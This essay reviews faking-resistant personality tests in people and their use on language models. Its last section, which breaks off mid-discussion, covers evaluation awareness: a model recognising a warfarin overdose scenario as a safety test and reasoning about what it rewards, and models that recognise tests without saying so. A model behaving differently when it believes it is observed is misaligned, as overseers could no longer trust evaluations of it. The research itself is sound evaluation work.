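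Faked scores still carry some information. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared validity coefficients, the correlations between test scores and outcomes such as job performance, across 80 pairs of honest and motivated groups. For each of the Big Five, the coefficients were lower in the motivated groups by at least 0.05 on average. That is a substantial loss for personality tests, whose coefficients are usually small. A recent review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), concludes that faking lowers validity but that the tests still have some predictive value.

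### What people can do and what they will do

Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, from tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires. People taking an intelligence test are supposed to do as well as they can. On a personality questionnaire, they report what they would commonly do, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015). Cronbach's example was a courteous employee. An interview can show only that an applicant is capable of courtesy, but the employer needs to know whether it lasts through an ordinary working day.

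Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, applied the distinction to supermarket cashiers. They compared the cashiers' speed and accuracy in everyday work with their performance on a short test in which they knew they were being timed and tried to do their best. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that the two were only slightly correlated. They add that employers usually use tests of maximum performance to select people but judge them on typical performance, which may be one reason hiring tests predict so little.

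Supervisors' ratings of the cashiers agreed more with the short test than with the everyday records. One explanation is that cashiers work harder when a supervisor is nearby, so supervisors rarely see typical performance.

Sackett and colleagues argued that performance approaches its maximum when people know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try hard, and have a task short enough to sustain the effort. Everyone is then highly motivated, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), tested this with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on two retailers' websites. During one period, an experimenter's presence made it clear that their work was being observed.

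| | Before observation | During observation | After observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with attention to the task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge of the task | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

People did more work under observation, and how well they did it depended less on motivation and more on knowledge. Their performance in the two unobserved periods correlated at 0.73. Observed performance correlated at 0.65 with the first unobserved period and 0.49 with the second, so it was a useful but weaker guide to what people did when left alone. These correlations are much stronger than "only slightly" suggests, perhaps because everyone did one simple task in one sitting.

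Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Business students rated their classmates' teamwork over the term and during five days of intense evaluation. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it during the five days.

An applicant who fills in a personality questionnaire is in a similar position to the observed cashier. The questionnaire asks about typical behaviour, but the applicant knows that the answers count and can easily make a good impression for half an hour. The score may therefore partly measure the applicant's ability to make a good impression. When an experiment tells people to fake their answers, the score measures little besides that ability.

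### Scales meant to catch fakers

One early remedy was to add questions that almost nobody could honestly answer in the most flattering way. *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) presented 33 true-or-false statements about behaviour that is admirable but rare, or bad but common. One of them is "I have never intensely disliked anyone." Someone who claims many of these virtues is probably exaggerating, so a tester could discard that person's other answers or adjust them downwards.

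But people who really are unusually kind and self-controlled also score high on social desirability scales when they answer honestly. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social Desirability Scales*, tested whether the scales detect exaggeration by comparing people's self-descriptions with their spouses' descriptions of them. If they do, correcting for the scores should have brought the two descriptions closer together. In most cases the correction moved them further apart, which suggests that it was removing real differences in character.

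Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) reviewed many earlier studies in *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection*. They found that scores on social desirability scales correlated at 0.37 with emotional stability and 0.20 with conscientiousness. Removing the influence of these scales did not make personality tests better at predicting job performance.

In *Dishonest Responding or True Virtue?*, Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues (2015) gave people a chance to cheat without getting caught. People who scored high on a scale of this kind cheated less. However, they had little reason to fake their answers. Job applicants do have a reason, so a high score from an applicant could mean virtue or faking, and the scale can't distinguish the two.

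### Choosing between two compliments

Forced-choice questionnaires make it harder for people to claim every virtue. People choose between statements that are about equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I am kind to strangers", instead of rating each one separately. If neither choice makes a better impression, they have less reason to avoid the more accurate one.

Cao and Drasgow, in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings and found an average difference of only 0.06. Questionnaires that matched statements for desirability resisted faking best. Martínez and Salgado object that a single study of more than 120,000 people dominates this average. In that study, the people meant to answer honestly took the test alongside a real selection process, and nobody told them it was only for research. Both groups may therefore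 have been faking, which would make the difference small whatever the format.

Martínez and Salgado combined 82 samples. Their results for real applicants who took the most common forced-choice format support the method for some traits. Scores for emotional stability rose by only 0.05, compared with the 0.44 that Birkeland and colleagues found with mostly ordinary questionnaires, and scores for extraversion did not rise at all. But scores for conscientiousness still rose by 0.35, compared with 0.45 in Birkeland and colleagues' study. Forced choice therefore helps least with conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts job performance.

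Even the 0.35 for conscientiousness may depend on very few studies. It comes from nine samples totalling 93,840 people, while the eight samples for extraversion total only 6,866, so one or two very large samples probably account for most of the conscientiousness result. Martínez and Salgado criticise the earlier work for the same weakness.

Conscientiousness may be hard to protect from faking because two statements that are equally flattering in general are rarely equally flattering for a particular job. Someone applying to be an accountant will see at once that finishing things matters more than being kind to strangers. Consistent with this, Cao and Drasgow found that scores were inflated more for traits highly relevant to the job.

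Forced choice also creates a scoring problem. In its purest form, which psychologists call ipsative, everyone's scores add up to the same total. Suppose Ana is far more organised and far kinder than Ben, but both are more organised than kind. They will make the same choices and get the same scores. The test shows which of a person's traits is strongest, but not that Ana has more of both.

Ipsative tests fix the total score, so anyone who inflates one trait has to give up points on another. When experiments told the same people to answer these tests honestly and then to fake, conscientiousness rose by 1.08 and agreeableness fell by 0.49. The rise in conscientiousness is larger than the 0.89 for ordinary questionnaires, though it comes from only 366 people. Partly ipsative questionnaires relax the fixed total so testers can compare people. The meta-analyses that Martínez and Salgado review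 also found that these questionnaires predicted performance best among forced-choice formats, which is better evidence for using them than their resistance to faking.

### A machine that seems to know the answer

Another approach is to leave the question as it is and make lying seem pointless. In *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971), Jones and Sigall described how to do this with a fake lie detector. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a volunteer and explains that the machine can read true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To convince the volunteer, the experimenter asks questions that the volunteer answered earlier on a form, which the experimenter has secretly seen, and makes the machine display the same answers. The volunteer then has to predict what the machine will show for new questions. A volunteer who believes in the machine expects it to expose a lie, and so has a reason to tell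 the truth.

An early study using the method, *Current Stereotypes* (Sigall and Page, 1971), found that white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they thought a machine was checking their answers. *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people connected to the machine generally gave less socially desirable answers, with an average effect size of about d = 0.4.

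Volunteers who think the machine will expose hidden prejudice might overestimate how prejudiced they are, so a less flattering answer is not always more accurate. Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978) addressed this problem in *The Bogus Pipeline as Lie Detector* by asking about something they could check. An accomplice secretly told students about a test they were going to take. When the experimenter later asked whether they had known about it, students connected to the machine were more likely to confess. This is good evidence that the method reduces deliberate lying about something people remember.

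The bogus pipeline gives weaker evidence about traits, because people can confess only what they know about themselves. Someone who sincerely believes they are fair will say so even if they think a machine can detect lies. The method also requires researchers to deceive volunteers, and it stops working once people have heard of it.

### Answers that do not incriminate anyone

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, instead made it safe for people to answer truthfully. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many employees have stolen from their employer. Each employee spins a spinner that the researcher cannot see. With probability p it lands on "I have stolen from my employer", and otherwise it lands on "I have never stolen from my employer". The employee says only whether the statement is true. A "yes" doesn't show that the employee stole, because it could come from a thief who got the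 first statement or from one who has never stolen and got the second.

The researcher can still work out the proportion of thieves. Let π be that proportion and λ the proportion of "yes" answers. Thieves who get the first statement make up a share pπ of all employees, and honest employees who get the second make up (1 − p)(1 − π). Both groups answer "yes", so

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

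Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.7 and 40% of employees answer "yes", the estimate is

π = (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25

or 25%. The method fails if p is 0.5, because thieves and honest employees would then be equally likely to say "yes".

The 25% is the share of thieves in the whole group, and it doesn't show which employees they are. Among employees who say "yes", the share of thieves is 0.7 × 0.25 / 0.40, or about 44%, so an employer who dismissed everyone who answered "yes" would dismiss more honest people than thieves. Among those who say "no", the share is 12.5%.

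Privacy also costs precision. With 1,000 employees, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.40 ≈ 0.039

or about 3.9 percentage points. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, it would be about 1.4 points. Randomised response therefore needs eight times as many people to be as precise, and it is worth using only if direct questions produce a lot of lying.

The estimate is also sensitive to people who don't follow the rules. Some honest employees may dislike saying "yes" to anything about theft, even when the spinner requires it. If one in ten of the people who should say "yes" says "no" instead, λ falls from 40% to 36% and the estimate falls from 25% to 15%. If λ falls below 30%, the estimate becomes negative.

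*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) covers studies in which researchers could check people's answers against records. People failed to admit the behaviour in about 38% of cases with randomised response and about 42% in face-to-face interviews. The method's guarantee of privacy helped, but most people who would otherwise have lied still did.

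### Reasoning problems that are really about aggression

Unlike all of these methods, conditional reasoning tests conceal which trait the researcher is interested in. James (1998), in *Measurement of Personality via Conditional Reasoning*, started from the idea that people want to see their own behaviour as reasonable. Aggressive people, for instance, tend to assume that others have hostile motives, because that makes their own aggression look like self-defence. These assumptions should affect which arguments they find convincing.

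The test looks like a set of logic problems. In one well-known example, American cars improved after their makers began to lose customers to Japanese companies, and the test-taker chooses the conclusion that follows most logically. Two of the four options are plainly illogical. The other two are defensible. One is that the Japanese used to know more about building good cars, and the other is that the American companies had deliberately built cars to wear out so they could make money from spare parts. James expected aggressive people to choose the second more often because it assumes a malicious motive. Choosing it once means little, so the score depends on a pattern across many problems.

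LeBreton, Barksdale and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement Issues Associated With Conditional Reasoning Tests*, found that job applicants scored about the same on a conditional reasoning test as people with no job at stake. But people could fake the test once the researchers told them what it measured. The test resists faking because its purpose is disguised, and only for as long as people don't know that purpose.

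The evidence that the test predicts aggression is weaker than it first seemed. In a 2005 review of 11 studies, James and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.44 with behaviour such as absence, theft and violence in sports. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* (Berry, Sackett and Tobares, 2010) covered a larger set of studies and found an average correlation of only 0.16 with harmful behaviour at work and 0.14 with job performance. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people in harmful behaviour at work.

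Harmful acts at work are rare and often go undetected, which limits how well any test can seem to predict them. Berry and colleagues found higher correlations when they left out studies with rare yes-or-no outcomes. But a correlation of 0.16 would be disappointing for an ordinary test, and it is not obvious why a test should get credit for being disguised if the disguised part predicts so little.

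### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses how fast people respond instead of what they say. In the version for racial attitudes, people use two keys to sort faces as Black or white and words as pleasant or unpleasant. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairings are reversed. People who associate white faces with pleasant things should find the first round easier and respond faster.

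The score is the difference between the average response times, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, gets

(850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

In the first experiment, nearly everyone responded faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. In the second, Japanese Americans and Korean Americans each tended to favour their own group. Both results are what we would expect from a test of attitudes, but they concern differences between groups and are weaker evidence that an individual's score is accurate.

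Individual scores are rather unstable. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, estimate that the correlation between two attempts by the same people averages about 0.50. People who already know the test can also fake their scores to some extent, mostly by slowing down in the easier round.

The bigger dispute is about whether IAT scores predict behaviour. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, found an average correlation of 0.24 between racial IATs and measures of behaviour and judgement, about twice the figure for direct questions. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, found a correlation of only about 0.14 and concluded that the IAT did no better than direct questions. The estimates differ partly because Oswald and colleagues included every outcome the studies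 reported, while Greenwald and colleagues concentrated on outcomes they thought the IAT should predict.

If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 54% of people with above-average IAT scores would also discriminate more than average, compared with 46% of people with below-average scores. That difference is too small to justify judging an individual by their score. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) accept this in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, but they argue that a small effect can matter when it affects very many people, or the same people repeatedly. This is a reasonable argument that small biases can be important, but it doesn't show that the IAT measures them, since something else the test picks up could also produce a correlation of this size.

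*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants and examined whether changing people's implicit scores also changes their behaviour. Many procedures changed scores on the IAT and similar tests, usually by a small amount. Behaviour changed less, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour.

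Defenders of implicit measures reply that most of these studies lasted a single session and measured behaviour crudely, so they could easily have missed a real effect. A brief exercise might also change what comes to mind during the test without changing an association built up over years. In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) suggest instead that implicit bias belongs more to situations than to individuals, which would explain why individual scores are unstable while regional averages are stable and track racial inequality. If they are right, the IAT may measure something real, but not the hidden personal trait that made the test famous.

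### Hard to fake is not the same as valid

Hiding a test's purpose can reduce faking, but it does not by itself make the test valid. A personality test scored by coin toss would be impossible to fake and would measure nothing. The conditional reasoning test and the IAT are much more valid than that, but openly worded questionnaires, which people can fake easily, sometimes predict behaviour just as well.

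Disguise makes validity harder to establish. When a questionnaire asks people whether they lose their temper, the wording gives some reason to think the answers reflect aggression. But a preference for one explanation of car sales is related to aggression, or a delay of 150 milliseconds to prejudice, only if a psychological theory is correct, so a disguised test needs more evidence from behaviour than an open one. The best evidence would be a record of what people do when they don't think they are being tested, such as the cashiers' everyday speed. For the traits people most want to hide, such records are scarce and biased. A company's theft records, for example, include only the employees it caught.

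## Do faking-resistant tests work on language models?

Language models tend to answer personality questionnaires as job applicants do, in ways that make them look good, and researchers have tried several remedies from psychology. Forced-choice questions reduce this distortion, but that is a narrower problem than finding a hidden trait. Tests that disguise their purpose have worked less well, partly because a model may recognise it.

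### How models answer a personality questionnaire

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw one statement at a time, its average scores were near the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, from 2.87 for neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) to 3.64 for agreeableness. When it saw 20 at a time, neuroticism fell to 2.02 and the other four traits rose to between 3.74 and 4.41. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, larger than the typical shift in people told to fake.

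The models seemed to react to signs of a personality test. Given five of the statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single statement came from a Big Five survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five statements together. Paraphrasing the statements did not reduce this change in answers. Reversing their meaning roughly halved the change, so a habit of agreeing with statements can explain only part of it.

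The answers to single statements may not be honest. A score near 3 may mean only that the model had no clear reason to lean either way. The experiment shows that the scores depend on how obvious the test is, but it doesn't show which scores describe the model.

### Choosing between equal virtues

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a forced-choice questionnaire for models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 100 statements was, from 1 to 9. In a separate check on single trait words, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs in which the two statements concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable. The largest gap in any pair was 0.18 points.

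Some pairs contain two virtues, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and others contain two faults, such as "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties". The model answers on a scale from 1, if the left statement is much more accurate, to 7, if the right one is. For comparison, the models also rated the same 60 statements one by one.

Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took both versions. Each model answered as 50 invented people rather than as itself, and Okada and colleagues set each person's levels on the five traits in advance. Each invented person answered once when told to be honest and once when told to give a really good impression. The researchers estimated trait levels with a statistical model that avoids the fixed total of ipsative scoring, then measured how much the second instruction changed those estimates.

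Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons. With ordinary ratings, instructing the models to impress shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction in all 45. With forced choice, the shift was significant in only 4.

However, under honest instructions, forced choice usually recovered the assigned trait levels somewhat less accurately than ordinary ratings did. Most of the forced-choice results still correlated with the assigned levels at 0.50 or more, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The comparison is a little unfair to forced choice, because presenting 60 statements in pairs yields only 30 answers, half as many as rating each one separately.

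Faked answers can be inaccurate even when the average shift is small. Suppose three invented people have conscientiousness levels of −1, 0 and 1, and that the model, when told to impress, gives the middle answer to every pair, so all three score 0. The shifts of 1, 0 and −1 average zero, so by this measure the test resisted faking perfectly, even though the scores no longer distinguish the three people. The accuracy results come from honest answers, so they cannot rule this out.

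The prompts in the experiment contained both a description of the "true" personality and the instruction to fake. The study therefore shows that matched pairs limit how much a model can improve a character's image on request, but not that they would reveal a trait the model conceals of its own accord. Pairing two faults could help in principle, since neither choice looks good, but a harmless model and one that is both vengeful and lazy might give the same middle answer to the pair about revenge and shirking.

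### Associations without reaction times

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for models whose activations are not public. GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, it declined to choose 98% of the time.

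In the word-association test, the model receives a list of words and writes one of two labels beside each. The score is the share of one category's words that get the stereotyped label, plus the same share for the other category, minus 1. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall preference. In one answer, GPT-4 put "girl" beside five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" beside five of seven sciences, which gives

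5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

In one case, a model put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations matching 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

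Bai and colleagues also tested the decisions models make. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Questions that compared two people produced more bias than questions about one person at a time.

Word associations predicted these decisions. A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, enough to turn an even chance into about 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so some of the link may come from staying consistent with the pairings it had just written. The decisions also closely resemble the association test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of decision.

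The human test measures how long people take to press the correct key for each word. The model version has no reaction times or correct answers, and the model chooses pairings openly. Its score therefore shows which pairings the model produces when the task gives it little else to go on. It does not show that the model is trying to overcome an automatic association, and it cannot distinguish endorsing a stereotype from repeating words that appear together in text. In the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) argues that we should expect such associations from models trained on vast amounts of text, and that their apparent size depends on which prompts researchers choose.

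The score can also exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped label a probability of 0.6 for every word. If it samples labels with those probabilities, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, but if it always writes the more likely label, its score is 1.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used the number of tokens a model wrote while reasoning as a substitute for reaction time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 wrote more when a pairing went against a common association. This resembles people's slower responses to such pairings, but a model might also write more because it is considering whether the pairing is offensive.

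Reasoning can change a model's score. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-association test on newer models for 15 of the stereotypes. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
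| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude row is a better test of reasoning's effect, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model. Reasoning did not reduce associations for words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but tend to appear in bad and good contexts respectively. So it does not weaken all associations. Claude may be less biased when it reasons, or it may recognise a stereotype test and avoid the stereotyped answers. Apsel and Jones say the scores alone cannot show which, and suggest reading the models' reasoning.

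A method that hides a test's purpose from people can fail to do so with models. In a factorial survey, people judge short descriptions in which many details vary at once, so it is less obvious that the researcher is interested in, say, religion. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to eleven models, and each survey to about 500 people. In one, people in Germany rated how close a relationship they could imagine with the person described, and they gave lower ratings to Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models instead rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. Yet models still showed negative biases in tasks that mentioned the groups less explicitly.

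Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a disadvantaged group is enough to trigger the polite behaviour that models learn in post-training, however many other details surround the name. If so, the favourable ratings reflect a real tendency to favour Syrians when a prompt identifies them as Syrian, though that tendency may not extend to prompts that only hint at it. Other indirect methods have had more success. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work in which models avoided claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when asked indirectly.

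### What a model's rating of itself measures

A researcher could also ask a model to rate itself and check the rating against the model's activations. Martorell and Bianchi did this in *Don't Ask* (2026) for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked it to rate, for instance, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and the rating before continuing. They took one probe reading from the model's last answer before the question and another at the start of its reply to the question.

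Across the 32 combinations of eight models and four states, the rating had a significant positive relationship with the earlier reading in 13 and with the later reading in 19. Even within those combinations, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, while the later one explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell.

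Any question seemed to disturb the reading. Martorell and Bianchi found that the reading at the start of the model's reply to the rating question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from the reading at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last answer made just as much difference. The ratings were also not very specific. A rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where random matching would give 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the wellbeing rating was related much more closely to the probe for interest than to the one for wellbeing. Larger models did no better on this test.

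These results count against the ratings only to the extent that the probes are accurate. The probes came from contrastive prompting, which for wellbeing contrasted "happy" with "sad". Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes by steering with them and by instructing the models to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible. Both checks suggest that the probes track happiness that a model displays on request. If a model represents unprompted happiness differently, as seems to be partly true of deception, a poor match between rating and probe could be due to an error in the probe.

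The size of the disturbance is also hard to interpret. The probes come from averages over whole answers, but the later reading comes from a single token, where the model is about to write a digit. Steering along the probes changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings are not arbitrary. But a rating that barely reflects the model's last answer is a poor way to find a trait, even in a model that isn't faking.

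### Two sensible ways to unpack the shopping

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose between actions instead of describing themselves. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, modesty and financial risk-taking. Each scenario offers two options that are meant to be equally sensible, so that the model cannot just pick the good one. In one, six bags of mixed-up groceries are on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can either sort everything first or leave it in the bags and find things as it needs them. Other scenarios have the model advise a user or carry out a task.

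The models' choices often differed from their answers to questionnaires about the same patterns, with an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. This gap is hard to interpret because choice rates and questionnaire scores use different scales. For example, a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 converts to 75%, so a model that rates itself 4 for organisation and picks the organised option 90% of the time has a gap of 15 points, even though both results describe an organised model.

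The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested. A model can therefore misdescribe its behaviour without trying to look good, and a test that only removes the incentive to look good will not correct this.

The choices were consistent within a setting. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half, results from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. Between settings, the average correlation was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.37. A model's answers about what it would do itself therefore predict its other answers of that kind better than they predict how it carries out a task.

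Matching the options did not guarantee that a vector captured only the intended preference, either. Liu and colleagues extracted one set of vectors from the answers for each option and another from written reasons for preferring it. The two sets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. Both kinds of vector could make Llama-3.1-8B leave the groceries in the bags. The model explained that this was more flexible when steered with the vector from reasons, but wrote that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack when steered with the vector from answers. The vector from answers had captured something closer to apathy than to a preference for improvising.

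This design is better for measuring differences in style than dangerous traits. There are two reasonable ways to unpack groceries, but it is hard to think of a malicious act that is as sensible as the kind alternative. To make the two options equally acceptable, a writer may have to remove what made the malicious one malicious.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Researchers can reset a model and repeat a test thousands of times. This helps association tests because the model doesn't remember earlier attempts, and averaging removes much of the random variation that makes a person's IAT score unstable. But averaging cannot correct an error caused by the test's wording if every run uses the same wording. Resetting the model also allows comparisons that are impossible with people, such as Martorell and Bianchi's two versions of one conversation, with and without the question.

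Randomised response is meant to hide who in a group is guilty. It can't do this when one model gives all the answers, because the estimate is then about that model.

Researchers can also read a model's activations and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In an association test, the probabilities would distinguish a preference of 0.6 from one of 0.99 even if the model writes the same label both times. The bogus pipeline, which relies on subjects believing in a fake lie detector, could use a working probe instead. Researchers would then have less need to convince the model that lying is pointless, provided the probe detects lies that nobody instructed the model to tell.

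Models' training text probably includes published tests and the research on how to interpret them. Conditional reasoning tests are the most vulnerable, because they resist faking only while people don't know their purpose. Scales meant to catch fakers are also at risk, since a model that recognises the scale can admit to a few small faults. New items may help, but Salecha and colleagues' paraphrases made little difference, so a model can recognise a test by its form even when the wording is new. Forced choice should be the least affected, because someone who knows how it works still has to choose between two equally flattering statements.

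Finally, testing one model many times does not produce a sample of many respondents. For one of their surveys, Weeber and colleagues collected 76,800 answers from each model, which is a great deal of evidence, but only about that model. This is a problem for forced-choice tests, because their scoring depends on comparing many respondents. Okada and colleagues had to create respondents by having each model play 50 characters. Bai and colleagues similarly treated repeated runs of GPT-4 as different individuals.

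Validity is harder to establish when there are few models to test. Psychologists check a test by correlating scores with behaviour across hundreds of people. With nine models, a correlation must be about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are hardly independent. The traits may not carry over to models either. The Big Five came from studying which characteristics vary together in people, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the groupings behind some human personality scales do not appear in models.

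Tests that count what a model does are least affected by the lack of a population of models. A developer about to release a model needs to know how often it misbehaves, and can estimate this from the model's choices in many realistic scenarios without comparing it to others.

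## Does a model behave differently when it believes it is being tested?

Counting what a model does in realistic scenarios measures a tendency well only if the model would do the same when the stakes are real. A model that recognises a test may act differently. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without mentioning the test or changing its behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a test in which a dispensing system is about to release warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose while no pharmacist is on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 calls this "a classic agentic safety test", considers what the test probably rewards, and decides to alert someone without changing the prescription itself. Mythos 5 clearly recognised the test, but it might have done the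 same in a real pharmacy. To find out whether the recognition affected its decision, a researcher has to compare its behaviour with and without the belief that it is being tested.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared whether six models recognize a test with whether they mention it. It used a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to an AI evaluator with talking to a real user. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished MASK honesty benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Noël's work suggests that some of this separation may come from differences in how tests and real messages are written.

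The models then answered each of 1,000 MASK questions three times, and a judge model checked the answers for signs of test awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and the highest rank correlation in any model was 0.19.

That correlation is less damning than it looks. If 6% of answers mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of them above all the others would have a correlation of only

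√(3 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.41

The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, a random direction reached a higher peak correlation than the probe. But every question came from a benchmark, so the models may have recognised nearly all of them, leaving the probe little variation to predict.

Steering activations towards the "evaluator" side made several models mention tests more and raised the judge's average score by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction can therefore influence whether a model mentions a test, even though it does not predict when the model will do so without steering.

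If a model mentions being tested less often, that is poor evidence that it recognizes tests less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, while the earlier Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

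A model can also mention being tested more often for reasons that have little to do with recognizing tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, that model commented on being tested about 30% more than Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's audits. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them.

Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested has a different problem, since the question may suggest the idea. Anthropic used this method on Mythos 5 alongside probes and a tool that translates activations into English descriptions. The three measures agreed only weakly. The probes gave about the same readings for test scenarios built from real coding sessions as for the real sessions, while the other two measures showed markedly more awareness in the test scenarios. A developer who relied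 on the probes would have thought these tests realistic. But all three measures rose as scenarios became more suspicious, so each probably tracks something relevant.

### Knowing that it is a test and knowing what it is for

The most direct way to find out whether the belief matters is to tell a model that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this with AI agents working on long tasks. During each task, the agent meets something relevant to safety, such as a warning or a restriction, and has to decide how to respond. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate greatly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

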